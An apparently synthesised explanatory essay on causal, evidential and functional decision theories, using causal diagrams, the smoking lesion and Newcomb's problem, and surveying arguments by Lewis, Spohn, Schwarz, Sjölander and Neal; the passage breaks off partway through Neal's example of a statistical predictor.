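# Causal and Logical Decision Theories in Newcomb-like Problems, and Causal Models in AI Safety Reasoning

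## The theories and the diagrams used to compare them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most decision theorists agree that an agent should weigh the possible results of each act by their probability and pick the act with the best average result. They disagree about which probability to use when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it, whether or not the act causes the results. Defenders of logical decision theories (LDT), a newer family, hold that one chooses the output of a decision procedure rather than a single act, wherever that procedure runs and wherever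 someone predicts it.

These views recommend different acts in Newcomb-like problems, where the act is evidence about something it does not cause, usually because the problem involves a predictor or a copy of the chooser. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser takes either an opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both that box and a transparent box holding $1,000 (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing, and nothing if she expected two-boxing. The chooser knows all this. Followers of CDT two-box, while followers of EDT and LDT one-box.

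Nobody has met such a predictor, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lists more ordinary cases with the same structure. In one, a disease and a habit share a cause. In another, two isolated players think so similarly that each one's move is evidence of the other's. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) expect AI systems to face such problems often, because other agents can copy or inspect their source code and weights.

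### Expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is the act, the sum is over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) measures how much the agent values o.

The weights have to vary with the act. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she has more fun if she doesn't study, and that she therefore shouldn't study. Suppose she would pass with probability 0.9 if she studied and 0.2 if she didn't, and that she assigns utility 1 to passing without fun, −8 to failing without fun, 5 to passing with fun and −2 to failing with fun. The expected utility of studying is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that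 of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

The student argued that one act is better in every possible state of the world and should therefore be chosen. This dominance argument works only if the states are independent of the act, and passing the exam is not independent of studying for it. Everyone agrees that the student's argument fails, but "independent" can mean either that the act doesn't change the state's probability or that it has no causal influence on the state. In a Newcomb-like problem, a state can be causally independent of the act but still probabilistically dependent on it. Requiring probabilistic independence leads to EDT, while requiring causal independence leads to CDT.

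### Conditioning and intervening

An evidential decision theorist reads "P(o if a)" as the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), which is the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a. With A for the act, x for whatever the agent has observed and E for expected value, the rule is:

EDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | A = a, Obs = x]

In effect, the agent asks how glad she would be to learn that she had done a. The theory is attractive because it needs only probabilities, which philosophers understand much better than causes. Bertrand Russell even wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. But conditional probability divides by P(a), so an agent who is certain that she won't do a cannot evaluate it.

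The main complaint against EDT is that the news of an act carries information about much more than the act's effects. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, offer a small example. A rational agent may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Given the news that she took the $1, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. Yet if she had taken the $1 with the rest of the world as it was, she would simply have been poorer. A causal decision theorist holds that the agent should go by what would have happened with the rest of the world as it was:

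CDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | do(A = a), Obs = x]

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention, the setting of a variable from outside. Older versions of CDT do not use it. Robert Stalnaker, in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, proposed weighting outcomes by the probability of a conditional of the form "if I were to do a, then o would obtain", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. Brian Skyrms and Lewis avoided such conditionals by averaging over hypotheses about what the agent can and cannot influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions agree in cases that meet their background assumptions. Pearl's version is the easiest to draw and to calculate with.

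### The smoking lesion

A causal model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. The usual teaching example is the smoking lesion. In the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the false idea that smoking does not cause cancer, and that an inborn condition causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The problem is set in an imaginary world where this is true, and the condition is called a lesion. A woman in that world enjoys smoking, cannot tell whether she has the lesion, and would mind cancer far more than going without cigarettes.

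```
          Lesion
         /      \
        v        v
    Smoking    Cancer
         \      /
          v    v
         Utility
```

The lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer, so the two are correlated in the population even though no arrow joins them, a pattern statisticians call confounding. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, turns this kind of diagram into equations, one per variable. Each equation expresses a variable as a function of its causes and a random term for everything the diagram leaves out. The equations run only from cause to effect, so the lesion helps determine whether a person smokes, but smoking has no effect on whether she has the lesion.

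This example uses invented numbers. In a population of 10,000, 20% have the lesion. Of those with the lesion, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Cancer develops in 50% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. There are then 1,600 smokers with the lesion and 1,600 without it, so half of all smokers have it, compared with only 400 of the 6,800 non-smokers. The smokers get 800 + 16 = 816 cancers, a rate of 25.5%, and the non-smokers get 200 + 64 = 264, a rate of 3.9%. Conditioning on smoking means looking only at the smokers, which gives a cancer rate of 25.5%.

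To intervene on smoking, written do(Smoking = yes), is to delete the equation for smoking and put the chosen value in its place. In the diagram this cuts the arrow from the lesion to smoking. Everything downstream of smoking responds to the new value, and everything upstream stays as it was, so the lesion remains at 20%. If some outside power made all 10,000 people smoke, the cancer rate would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%. If it made all of them refrain, the rate would again be 10.8%. Writing L for the lesion, S for smoking and C for cancer, the two calculations differ in a single factor:

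P(C | S = s) = Σ P(L = l | S = s) × P(C | L = l)

P(C | do(S = s)) = Σ P(L = l) × P(C | L = l)

Making a decision from these rates also requires knowing how much each outcome is worth. Yudkowsky and Soares value the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000, using dollars to represent utility.

| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancer, conditioning on the act | 25.5% | 3.9% |
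| Expected utility for an EDT agent | $746,000 | about $961,200 |
| Chance of cancer, intervening on the act | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Expected utility for a CDT agent | $893,000 | $892,000 |

With these figures, the EDT agent refrains from smoking and the CDT agent smokes. Most people side with the CDT agent. Refraining has no effect on the lesion and only makes one's estimate of one's health more optimistic. Lewis called this "managing the news."

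*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives a version that makes the point more starkly. Chewing gum protects against a fatal throat abscess, but a gene that makes people prone to abscesses also makes them chew gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die, compared with 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers among people without it. Chewers as a whole still die far more often than non-chewers, so an agent who goes by the overall rates will not chew gum, even though chewing would lower her risk of death whether or not she has the gene.

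Defenders of EDT reply that a real agent would have evidence about herself beyond the population figures. If the lesion works by producing a craving, she can feel whether she has the craving. Once she has taken that into account, smoking is no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT permits it. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the noticeable "tickle" the lesion would cause.

The defence depends on distinguishing population frequencies from the agent's own probabilities, a distinction Sjölander complains that decision theorists tend to blur. The 25.5% is a population frequency, whereas EDT and CDT concern the agent's own probabilities, and she need not treat herself as a smoker drawn at random. He adds a separate variable to the model for the agent's beliefs about it. But the version of EDT that recommends smoking because of the tickle also recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's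 problem, and many people liked EDT because it recommends one-boxing.

Yudkowsky and Soares oppose EDT, yet they criticize the problem more strongly than EDT's defenders do, calling it "badly confused". In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, and the correlation would vanish. The correlation survives only if the EDT agent lives among people who decide differently from her, doesn't know that they do, and is also ignorant of her own desires. They advise philosophers to abandon the example. It probably should be abandoned as a refutation of EDT, but it is still the clearest available exercise in the difference between conditioning and intervening.

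### The decision rule as a variable

In the lesion diagram the agent appears only as an act. Acts come from somewhere, however. A decision rule is the agent's mapping from what it observes to what it does, for instance "take an umbrella if and only if the sky is grey". MacDermott and colleagues give the rule a variable of its own and draw it as a cause of the act. Doing so makes a difference when something besides the act depends on the rule, as a prediction does. A predictor who studied the agent yesterday could not observe today's act, but she could find out how the agent decides:

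```
       Decision rule
         /      \
        v        v
      Act     Prediction
         \      /
          v    v
         Utility
```

An intervention on the act cuts the arrow from the rule to the act and leaves the rule and the prediction unchanged. An intervention on the rule changes both the act and the prediction.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, is the best worked out of the logical theories, and on it the agent should intervene on the rule. With R for the decision rule:

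FDT: choose the r that maximises E[U | do(R = r)]

This formula comes from MacDermott and colleagues, who let the agent choose a whole rule. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the agent sets only the output of her decision function for the observation she has actually made. The two formulas are equivalent when she observes nothing of interest. In both, she does not first revise her beliefs based on what she has seen. This feature, called updatelessness, matters once she can see what the predictor did.

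FDT is therefore much closer to CDT than its conclusions suggest. Both theories evaluate an option by setting one variable in a graph and recomputing whatever lies downstream. MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as a version of CDT with two amendments: the agent sets the rule instead of the act, and the arrows may stand for logical dependence as well as physical causation, which matters when she faces a copy of herself. Both theories maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a theorem of the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected-utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, leaves open how the agent should imagine the results of her options, and FDT and CDT differ only on that question.

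### What depends on the rule

The diagram with the predictor has the same shape as the diagram with the lesion. Gibbard and Harper held that the two kinds of problem share a structure, and a probability model of Newcomb's problem becomes a model of the smoking lesion if we relabel the disposition to take two boxes as "lesion" and the prediction as "cancer". An EDT agent or a CDT agent can use the relabelled model without further changes. Leaving the tickle defence aside, the EDT agent takes one box and refrains from smoking, while the CDT agent takes two boxes and smokes.

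An FDT agent cannot use the same model for both problems, because her decision rule affects different things in each. In one, the rule has an arrow to the prediction. In the other, the lesion case, it has an arrow to smoking but none to cancer, so setting it to "smoke" leaves her chance of cancer at 10.8%, and she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares use a more elaborate model, since the lesion has to act through the agent's desires. The lesion determines which of two utility functions she has, and therefore which of two procedures she runs. She smokes in that model too.

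Yudkowsky and Soares use subjunctive dependence to explain why a prediction depends on the agent's decision function when a cancer doesn't. Two processes are subjunctively dependent when they compute the same function, whether or not either causes the other. For example, if two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048, both will display 7336, though no signal passes between them. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is mere correlation, since making one a different colour would have left the other pink. A good predictor computes the agent's decision function, in her head or on scratch paper, while a lesion does not.

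The calculator example is persuasive up to a point, but it raises a difficulty. A function's output for a given input is logically necessary, so an agent who will in fact one-box, and who asks what would happen if her function returned "two-box", is asking about an impossibility, like someone who asks what would follow if 6288 + 1048 equaled 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This shows that people can do something like this reasoning, but not that there is a correct answer about which arrows leave the decision rule.

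MacDermott and colleagues raise the same worry by asking what evidence each theory would need. To apply EDT, one could watch similar agents face the same problem and record their acts and outcomes. To apply CDT, one would run a randomised trial, assigning acts from outside in a way no predictor could have foreseen. For FDT, nobody has yet described a procedure, even in principle, by which an agent could discover the logical dependencies she needs, so whoever applies the theory has to supply the graph.

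The three theories often recommend the same act. When the act is correlated only with things it causes, conditioning on the act, intervening on the act and intervening on the rule all give the same expected utility. But in Newcomb-like problems, a single arrow in the diagram can change which act a theory recommends, and a critic of FDT may fairly ask what justifies drawing it.

### The names

The logical theories have had several names. For some time, people knew that Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had an unpublished "timeless decision theory" (TDT). Wei Dai did not expect it to appear soon, and in *Towards a New Decision Theory* he built an alternative from ideas under discussion on the forum LessWrong and some of his own. *Timeline of decision theory* dates his post to 13 August 2009 and notes that the name "updateless decision theory"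 (UDT) came later. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a UDT agent as following the mapping from observations to actions that looks best by the beliefs she held before observing anything. Yudkowsky responded with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and in 2010 with the long paper that contains the chewing-gum case. That paper adds variables for the outputs of computations to ordinary causal diagrams. FDT followed in 2017, and Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* presented it in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. The family as a whole is called "logical decision theory". Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* treats TDT as a special case within it and concedes that no member is clearly ahead of the others in every respect.

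## Newcomb's problem: which variable does the chooser set?

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the full version, the predictor made his forecast yesterday. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if he expected the chooser to leave the visible $1,000 behind, and nothing if he expected her to take both boxes. She doesn't know what he forecast, and she cares only about money. Nothing she does now can move money into or out of the box.

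Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### The arithmetic

MacDermott and colleagues use a predictor who has been right in 99% of past cases. Suppose that this figure holds separately for people who take one box and for people who take both. An EDT agent conditions on her act, so she calculates:

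EU(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EU(two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. A CDT agent starts from the probability that the hidden box is full, whatever she thinks that is. Call it q. Her act has no effect on the contents, so q is the same for both options:

EU(one-box) = q × $1,000,000

EU(two-box) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of q. This is a dominance argument, like the exam student's. But taking a box, unlike studying, doesn't affect the state in question, so the causalist thinks dominance reasoning is appropriate here.

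The predictor could be much less accurate than 99% and the EDT agent would still take one box. If he is right with probability p about both kinds of chooser, she is indifferent when p × $1,000,000 = (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which gives p = 0.5005. She takes one box whenever p is higher.

Lewis states the condition more generally in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). One-boxing has the higher conditional expected utility when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. This form is safer because an overall success rate can mislead. If 99% of people take both boxes and a predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody, he is right 99% of the time, but the hidden box is always empty and EDT recommends taking both.

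Followers of CDT and FDT can use the same threshold for one-boxing. One-boxing gives up a guaranteed $1,000, so it is worth it only if it raises the probability of getting the $1,000,000 by more than 0.001. They disagree about how to measure that increase.

### What an intervention on the act cuts

The act and the prediction are correlated, but neither causes the other. The act comes too late to influence the prediction, and the chooser hasn't seen the prediction, so it can't influence her act. Her decision rule, or her predisposition to take one box or two, causes both. The diagrams below show the predictor graph from the previous section before and after each intervention. Capitals mark the variable being set.

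```
No intervention         do(Act = one-box)       do(Rule = one-box)

      Rule                    Rule                    RULE
     /    \                       \                  /    \
    v      v                       v                v      v
  Act   Prediction        ACT   Prediction        Act   Prediction
    \      /                \      /                \      /
     v    v                  v    v                  v    v
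      Money                   Money                   Money
```

Suppose the chooser initially thinks she is equally likely to have a one-boxing rule or a two-boxing rule. Her act always follows her rule, and the predictor reads the rule correctly 99% of the time.

Setting the act to "one-box" removes the arrow from rule to act, so the act is no longer evidence about the rule. The probability of a one-boxing rule therefore stays at 0.5. The rule still affects the prediction, so the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. The chooser's expected winnings are $500,000 if she sets the act to one-boxing and $501,000 if she sets it to two-boxing.

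No arrow runs into the rule in this diagram, so setting it to "one-box" removes no arrows. Because both arrows out of the rule remain, she one-boxes, the probability of a full box becomes 0.99, and her expected winnings are $990,000. If she sets the rule to "two-box", the probability of a full box is 0.01 and her expected winnings are $11,000.

Setting the act to one-boxing rather than two-boxing does not change the probability of the million, but setting the rule to one-boxing raises it by 0.98. Conditioning on the act also raises it by 0.98, because the agent's act is evidence about her rule, and her rule is evidence about the prediction. The EDT agent therefore gets the same figures as the FDT agent, but by treating her act as evidence rather than by setting her rule.

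A causalist can accept the arithmetic under the right-hand diagram but dispute whether the diagram describes anything the chooser can do today. If a surgeon rewired her brain this morning, yesterday's prediction would stay the same. Intervening on the rule changes the prediction only if "the rule" means something that was already in place when the predictor made it. MacDermott and colleagues observe that one-boxing here doesn't require FDT's logical notion of dependence, and that a version of CDT that chose rules instead of acts would also one-box. An agent will one-box if she treats herself as setting a variable upstream of the prediction. The real disagreement is over whether she is entitled to do that.

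### Why the one-boxers are rich

One-boxers have a blunt argument for their side, which is that they end up with more money. Let 1,000 people of each kind play against the 99% predictor:

| | Hidden box full | Hidden box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-boxers | 990 leave with $1,000,000 | 10 leave with nothing | $990,000 |
| 1,000 two-boxers | 10 leave with $1,001,000 | 990 leave with $1,000 | $11,000 |

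Lewis, himself a two-boxer, gives the standard wording of the taunt: "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" He answers that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. It wasn't there when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people he expected to be irrational. The reply goes back to Gibbard and Harper, and Joyce also endorses it. Lewis prefers to say that irrationality is "pre-rewarded", to avoid suggesting that the irrational act causes the reward. In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer named Chloe tells her one-boxing rival that comparing their winnings is unfair, since "you had more money in front of you".

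Chloe's point is visible in the table. Two-boxers do better by $1,000 both among the players with a full box and among those with an empty one. The one-boxers lead on average only because 99% of them found a full box and 99% of the two-boxers didn't. The chewing-gum case has the same pattern, and nobody treats the chewers' higher overall death rate as evidence that they chose badly. A one-boxer will say that this comparison begs the question, because having a full box depends on how one decides and having the gene doesn't. But that reply returns to the claim that the prediction depends on the decision, which the table alone doesn't support.

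Lewis wanted a reply that one-boxers would also have to accept. He asked whether everyone ought to agree that a good enough predictor can enrich the irrational, whatever rationality turns out to be. If one-boxers had to admit that a predictor could reward choices they consider irrational, the taunt would no longer count against two-boxers. He tried to construct such a case by having the predictor announce that he will now leave the million for anyone he expects to make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard.

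The predictor cannot reward whichever choice EDT rejects, because every possibility leads to a contradiction. If EDT rejects one-boxing, the million goes to predicted one-boxers, so it is very probable given one-boxing, and EDT recommends one-boxing. If EDT rejects two-boxing, the million goes to predicted two-boxers, and EDT recommends two-boxing. If EDT rejects neither, the predictor never leaves a million, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 and EDT rejects one-boxing. Someone objected in discussion that an EDT agent might be certain from the start that she would do the rational thing, which would leave the probability of the million given the other act undefined and so avoid the contradiction. Lewis answered that a person who is certain what she will do is no longer deliberating.

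An EDT agent can be unlucky, but while choosing she can't expect the choice that is rational by her theory to leave her poorer. A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem does expect this. Lewis concluded, with regret, that the two sides had reached a "standoff", and *Richness and rationality* (2018) also argues that the argument from riches doesn't resolve the debate. That seems right. The EDT agent's advantage follows from EDT's definition of a rational choice as the one after which the agent can expect to be best off, so it would be odd to count it as independent evidence for the theory.

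The causalist can also concede that she would have benefited from being disposed to take one box before the predictor made its prediction, but deny that this makes it rational to take one box now.

### Spohn: a decision made early enough

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had been an "ardent two-boxer" since 1976, but after some decades the causalist reply that the world rewards irrationality began to sound "self-pitying" to him. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) keeps causal decision theory but redraws the causal graph, and argues that the theory then recommends taking one box.

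He approaches Newcomb's problem through the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers a man $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, he intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make him feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The money depends only on a brain scan of his intention, so by noon he will have no reason to drink. He can see this in advance, so it seems he can't honestly form the intention, and he loses the money.

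Spohn's remedy is to separate the decision from the action, which most diagrams combine in one box. For Spohn, making up one's mind includes refusing to reopen the question. If the man makes up his mind in this sense before midnight, his decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, so he can compare the decisions by their ordinary causal effects. Deciding to drink brings $10,000 and a bad afternoon, and deciding not to drink brings neither. He decides to drink, and at noon he does so without reconsidering.

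Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that the prediction and the chooser's decision must have a common cause. On his graph, that cause can affect the act only through the decision. Since the chooser knows her own decision and can take it into account, the act of taking one box gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so she should take both. This argument is related to the tickle defence. Spohn instead makes the decision itself the common cause of the act and the prediction, because the predictor picks up on the decision. He calls this single change "almost shamefully simple". If her decision causes the prediction, a causalist should decide to take one box.

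Spohn can also explain why the problem tempts people to imagine backward causation. If we remove the decision from his graph and keep only the act, the prediction and the money, the act and the prediction are still correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. Spohn draws it from the act to the prediction and calls it a "shadow arrow". It represents the correlation due to their omitted common cause, the decision, and doesn't mean that the act affects the earlier prediction.

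Spohn's view differs from EDT because he counts evidence only when the agent's own decision is the common cause that produces it. He uses smoking as an example. In the usual case, he sides with CDT and recommends smoking. He then imagines a perverse variant in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by a route that doesn't pass through smoking. In that variant, a rational person shouldn't have the desire, and so shouldn't smoke.

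Spohn recognises a difficulty with timing. In the toxin puzzle the scientist asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem the chooser seems to start thinking only when she stands in front of the boxes, after the prediction. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that she discovers this commitment by deliberating. People believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it, and perhaps they can be committed to a choice in the same way. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

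The timing of the chooser's decision is a problem for Spohn's argument for one-boxing. If she had made up her mind before the forecast, advice comes too late by the time she deliberates. If she hadn't, nothing she decides now caused the forecast, and Spohn's graph is wrong for her case. His best answer is probably that a theory of rationality describes what a rational person was already committed to, and isn't meant to instruct someone who is still wavering. A causalist who wants instructions for that person will still take both boxes. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also concludes in favor of one-boxing, but does so by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

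Spohn's decision variable occupies the same place as the decision rule in FDT. Unlike in FDT, all the arrows in his model stand for ordinary physical causes. He therefore doesn't have to say what would follow if a function had a different output, but he does have to place the decision before the prediction.

### Is a choice an intervention?

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), keep the usual graph. They think much of the debate is misplaced, and that both camps could accept the rule of maximising expected utility conditional on what one does. An evidentialist conditions on the event of taking one box, while a causalist conditions on an intervention that brings the event about. Stern, in *Decision and intervention* (2019), quotes their diagnosis that the difference concerns the causal process of deciding rather than "normative principles". Causalists believe that an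 intervention occurs when someone decides, and evidentialists don't. Stern also notes that Glymour and Meek take no stand on whether agents should represent themselves as intervening.

If they are right, how many boxes to take is partly a factual question about what happens when people choose. That would be welcome, because there are ways to investigate such questions. Schwarz's blog post *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* argues that this view is mistaken.

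He first objects that the required interventions may not exist. In a causal model, intervening on an act requires an influence on it that is independent of its other causes, as when an experimenter pays people to take a drug they wouldn't otherwise have taken. If the chooser's dispositions fully determine what she does, and the predictor sometimes errs only because he has imperfect access to them, then there is no such influence on her act, and nothing counts as intervening on it. But she still faces a decision, as a robot would, and hardly anyone thinks that robots are outside the causal order.

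An influence on the chooser's act might be independent of her disposition and still not be her choice. Schwarz imagines random electromagnetic fluctuations in the chooser's muscles that occasionally make her grab one box or two. These break the link between her disposition and her act, so technically they are interventions. But she doesn't control them, and they don't respond to her beliefs or desires, so calculating what to expect given such a twitch is not a way to decide what to do. People can easily confuse interventions with choices, because in everyday speech a person who makes a free choice does intervene in the world.

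He takes a further difficulty from Stern, and it arises when the agent is unsure which causal model is true. Let I be an intervention variable and O some outcome that I doesn't affect. The agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On one of them I and O each have probability 0.9, independently, and on the other they each have probability 0.1, again independently. Before anything happens, her probability for O is 0.5. Given that I occurs, however, the hypothesis with the high probabilities becomes much more credible, rising from 0.5 to 0.9, and her probability for O becomes:

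0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The agent is certain that the intervention has no effect on the outcome, yet conditioning on it raises the outcome's probability from 0.5 to 0.82. If she followed Glymour and Meek's rule, she would intervene to get good news about which model was true. Conditioning on an intervention is therefore open to the same objection as conditioning on an act.

Stern's repair is to fix the agent's credence in each causal model before comparing the options, and to average:

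EU(a) = Σ Cr(K) × Σ P(o | do(a), K) × U(o)

The outer sum runs over the causal models K, and Cr(K) is the agent's credence in each. Cr(K) doesn't change with the act, so an option isn't rated higher for being evidence that a model favorable to the agent is true.

Schwarz accepts the repair and observes that it makes the "do" unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem the agent can use two causal models, one in which the hidden box is full and one in which it is empty. If the box is full, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, one-boxing yields nothing and two-boxing yields $1,000. Ordinary conditioning within each model is enough to obtain these values, and two-boxing yields $1,000 more in expectation whatever credences she gives the two models. This repeats the calculation with q. The resulting theory is roughly the one Lewis and Skyrms had proposed by the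 early 1980s, with causal models serving as their hypotheses about what the agent can influence.

An agent can deny that her choices are interventions and still take both boxes, provided that she holds the probability of a full box constant while she compares her options. Causalists hold it constant because the contents are already settled, while one-boxers let it vary with the option. The central disagreement is therefore about how to evaluate options, not about whether choices are interventions. Glymour and Meek had hoped to dissolve this kind of disagreement, but no discovery about the psychology of choice would end it.

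### Sjölander: scoring theories instead of acts

Sjölander complains that decision theorists announce who is right about Newcomb's problem without saying what it means to be right. He quotes Joyce, who says he is "convinced" of CDT's answer, and Levinstein and Soares, who say that EDT gets the case right, and finds no stated measure of performance in either. He proposes one and works out which theory does better by it.

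In his model of the problem, let D be the decision theory the agent follows, M her beliefs about the situation, and G the other facts the predictor may use, such as age, sex and education. The act A is 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, and the prediction Y uses the same code. The small prize is x and the large one z. Leaving out the random terms, the equations say that:

- D depends on G
- M depends on G and D
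- Y depends on G and D
- A depends on G, D and M
- U = xA + z(1 − Y)

As before, no arrow joins the act and the prediction. The important arrow runs from D to Y. A predictor might notice things that a person's decision theory affects, such as her eye movements, body language or brain activity. If so, changing her theory would change his prediction.

The measure of performance is the average utility that would result if a policy-maker imposed a theory d on the whole population, through education for example. In the notation used earlier it is E[U | do(D = d)], and it comes to:

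x × P(A = 1 | do(D = d)) + z × (1 − P(Y = 1 | do(D = d)))

Sjölander assumes that agents have true beliefs about the quantities their own decision theory uses. CDT agents then take both boxes, while EDT agents take one if act and prediction are correlated strongly enough in the population. That correlation must come from the population before the policy-maker intervened, because once everybody takes one box, there are no two-boxers left to compare with.

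Now let Δ be the effect of the imposed theory on the forecast, that is, the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing under CDT minus the probability that he forecasts it under EDT. Imposing CDT gains each person x and costs her z × Δ on average. CDT therefore scores higher than EDT when:

Δ < x/z

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001, so EDT scores higher if switching the population from EDT to CDT would change the forecast for more than one person in a thousand. This is Lewis's threshold, applied to a different quantity. An EDT agent compares 0.001 with the correlation between act and prediction, but here the comparison is with the causal effect of the theory on the prediction.

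The two can come apart completely, as an invented example shows. Half of a town went to a school that teaches EDT and half to a school that teaches CDT, and 99% of each school's graduates follow its teaching. One predictor just looks up which school a person attended. Another interviews her and identifies her current theory 99% of the time. Both are right about 99% of the townspeople. Then the policy-maker imposes a single theory on everyone:

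| | Δ | Average if all follow CDT | Average if all follow EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor looks up the school | 0 | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| Predictor identifies the current theory | 0.98 | $11,000 | $990,000 |

So the predictor's track record doesn't determine which theory scores higher. Sjölander also assumes that the predictor treats any two theories alike if they lead everyone to the same act. On that assumption, FDT would get the same score as EDT, as would any other theory that makes everyone take one box, so the result isn't specific to EDT.

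A policy-maker may do better still by having people randomise. If the predictor forecasts whichever act is more probable, someone who takes both boxes 49% of the time always finds the million and averages $1,000,490. Sjölander shows more generally that raising the rate of two-boxing increases the average payoff as long as each small increase raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by less than x/z times that increase. Nozick had already ruled out this strategy by having his predictor leave the box empty for anyone he expected to randomise.

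Sjölander's model specifies which comparison favours the one-boxers, which the argument from riches left vague, and shows why a causalist needn't be persuaded by it. He proves that CDT beats EDT on his measure whenever agents' beliefs are correct and their decision theory affects their utility only through their acts. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition, because the theory a person holds affects her winnings along a path from D to Y to U that doesn't pass through anything she does. A measure that includes this path evaluates a theory on more than the acts it recommends. For example, Sjölander suggests that following CDT might make people excessively introspective and so less happy. That would be a reason not to teach CDT, but hardly a reason to think that it recommends the wrong acts.

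The causalist can even accept the measure for its intended purpose. A policy-maker who follows CDT and acts before the predictor should look at the causal effects of her policy, which favour teaching EDT when Δ is above 0.001. This does not commit her to taking one box herself if she comes to the boxes after the predictor has left, because her act then has no effect on the forecast and two-boxing is worth exactly x more.

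Sjölander would reply that such a figure can be used to compare acts but not theories, and that a fair comparison needs one measure for all the theories. But his measure isn't neutral either. Scoring a theory by imposing it means intervening on a variable upstream of the prediction, as the FDT agent does when she evaluates her own options, and causalists deny that a person standing in front of the boxes can do that. For them, the score compares the results of teaching each theory to a population, and the theory with the better results may still recommend the worse act once the contents of the box are settled.

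## Newcomb's problem when the method of prediction is specified

Most versions of Newcomb's problem give the predictor's success rate but not his method. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) blames this omission for fifty-seven years of debate without agreement. He describes two methods of prediction in enough detail for the reader to examine what causes what. Neal uses CDT to argue that the chooser should take both boxes if the predictor relies on statistical patterns among people, but only one if the predictor simulates her thoughts.

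### A predictor who knows what kind of person she is

EDT recommends one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so a realistic Newcomb problem needs only a predictor somewhat better than chance. Neal's predictor sorts people into categories using ordinary facts such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Most traits vary between groups like these, and the tendency to take one box presumably does too.

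In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to category A, in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to category B, in which 55% do. If the predictor went by the majority choice in each category, he would be correct for 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. Neal wants equal accuracy for both, which the predictor can achieve by predicting one-boxing for everyone in B and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of people in A. He is then correct for about 77% of one-boxers and the same share of two-boxers.

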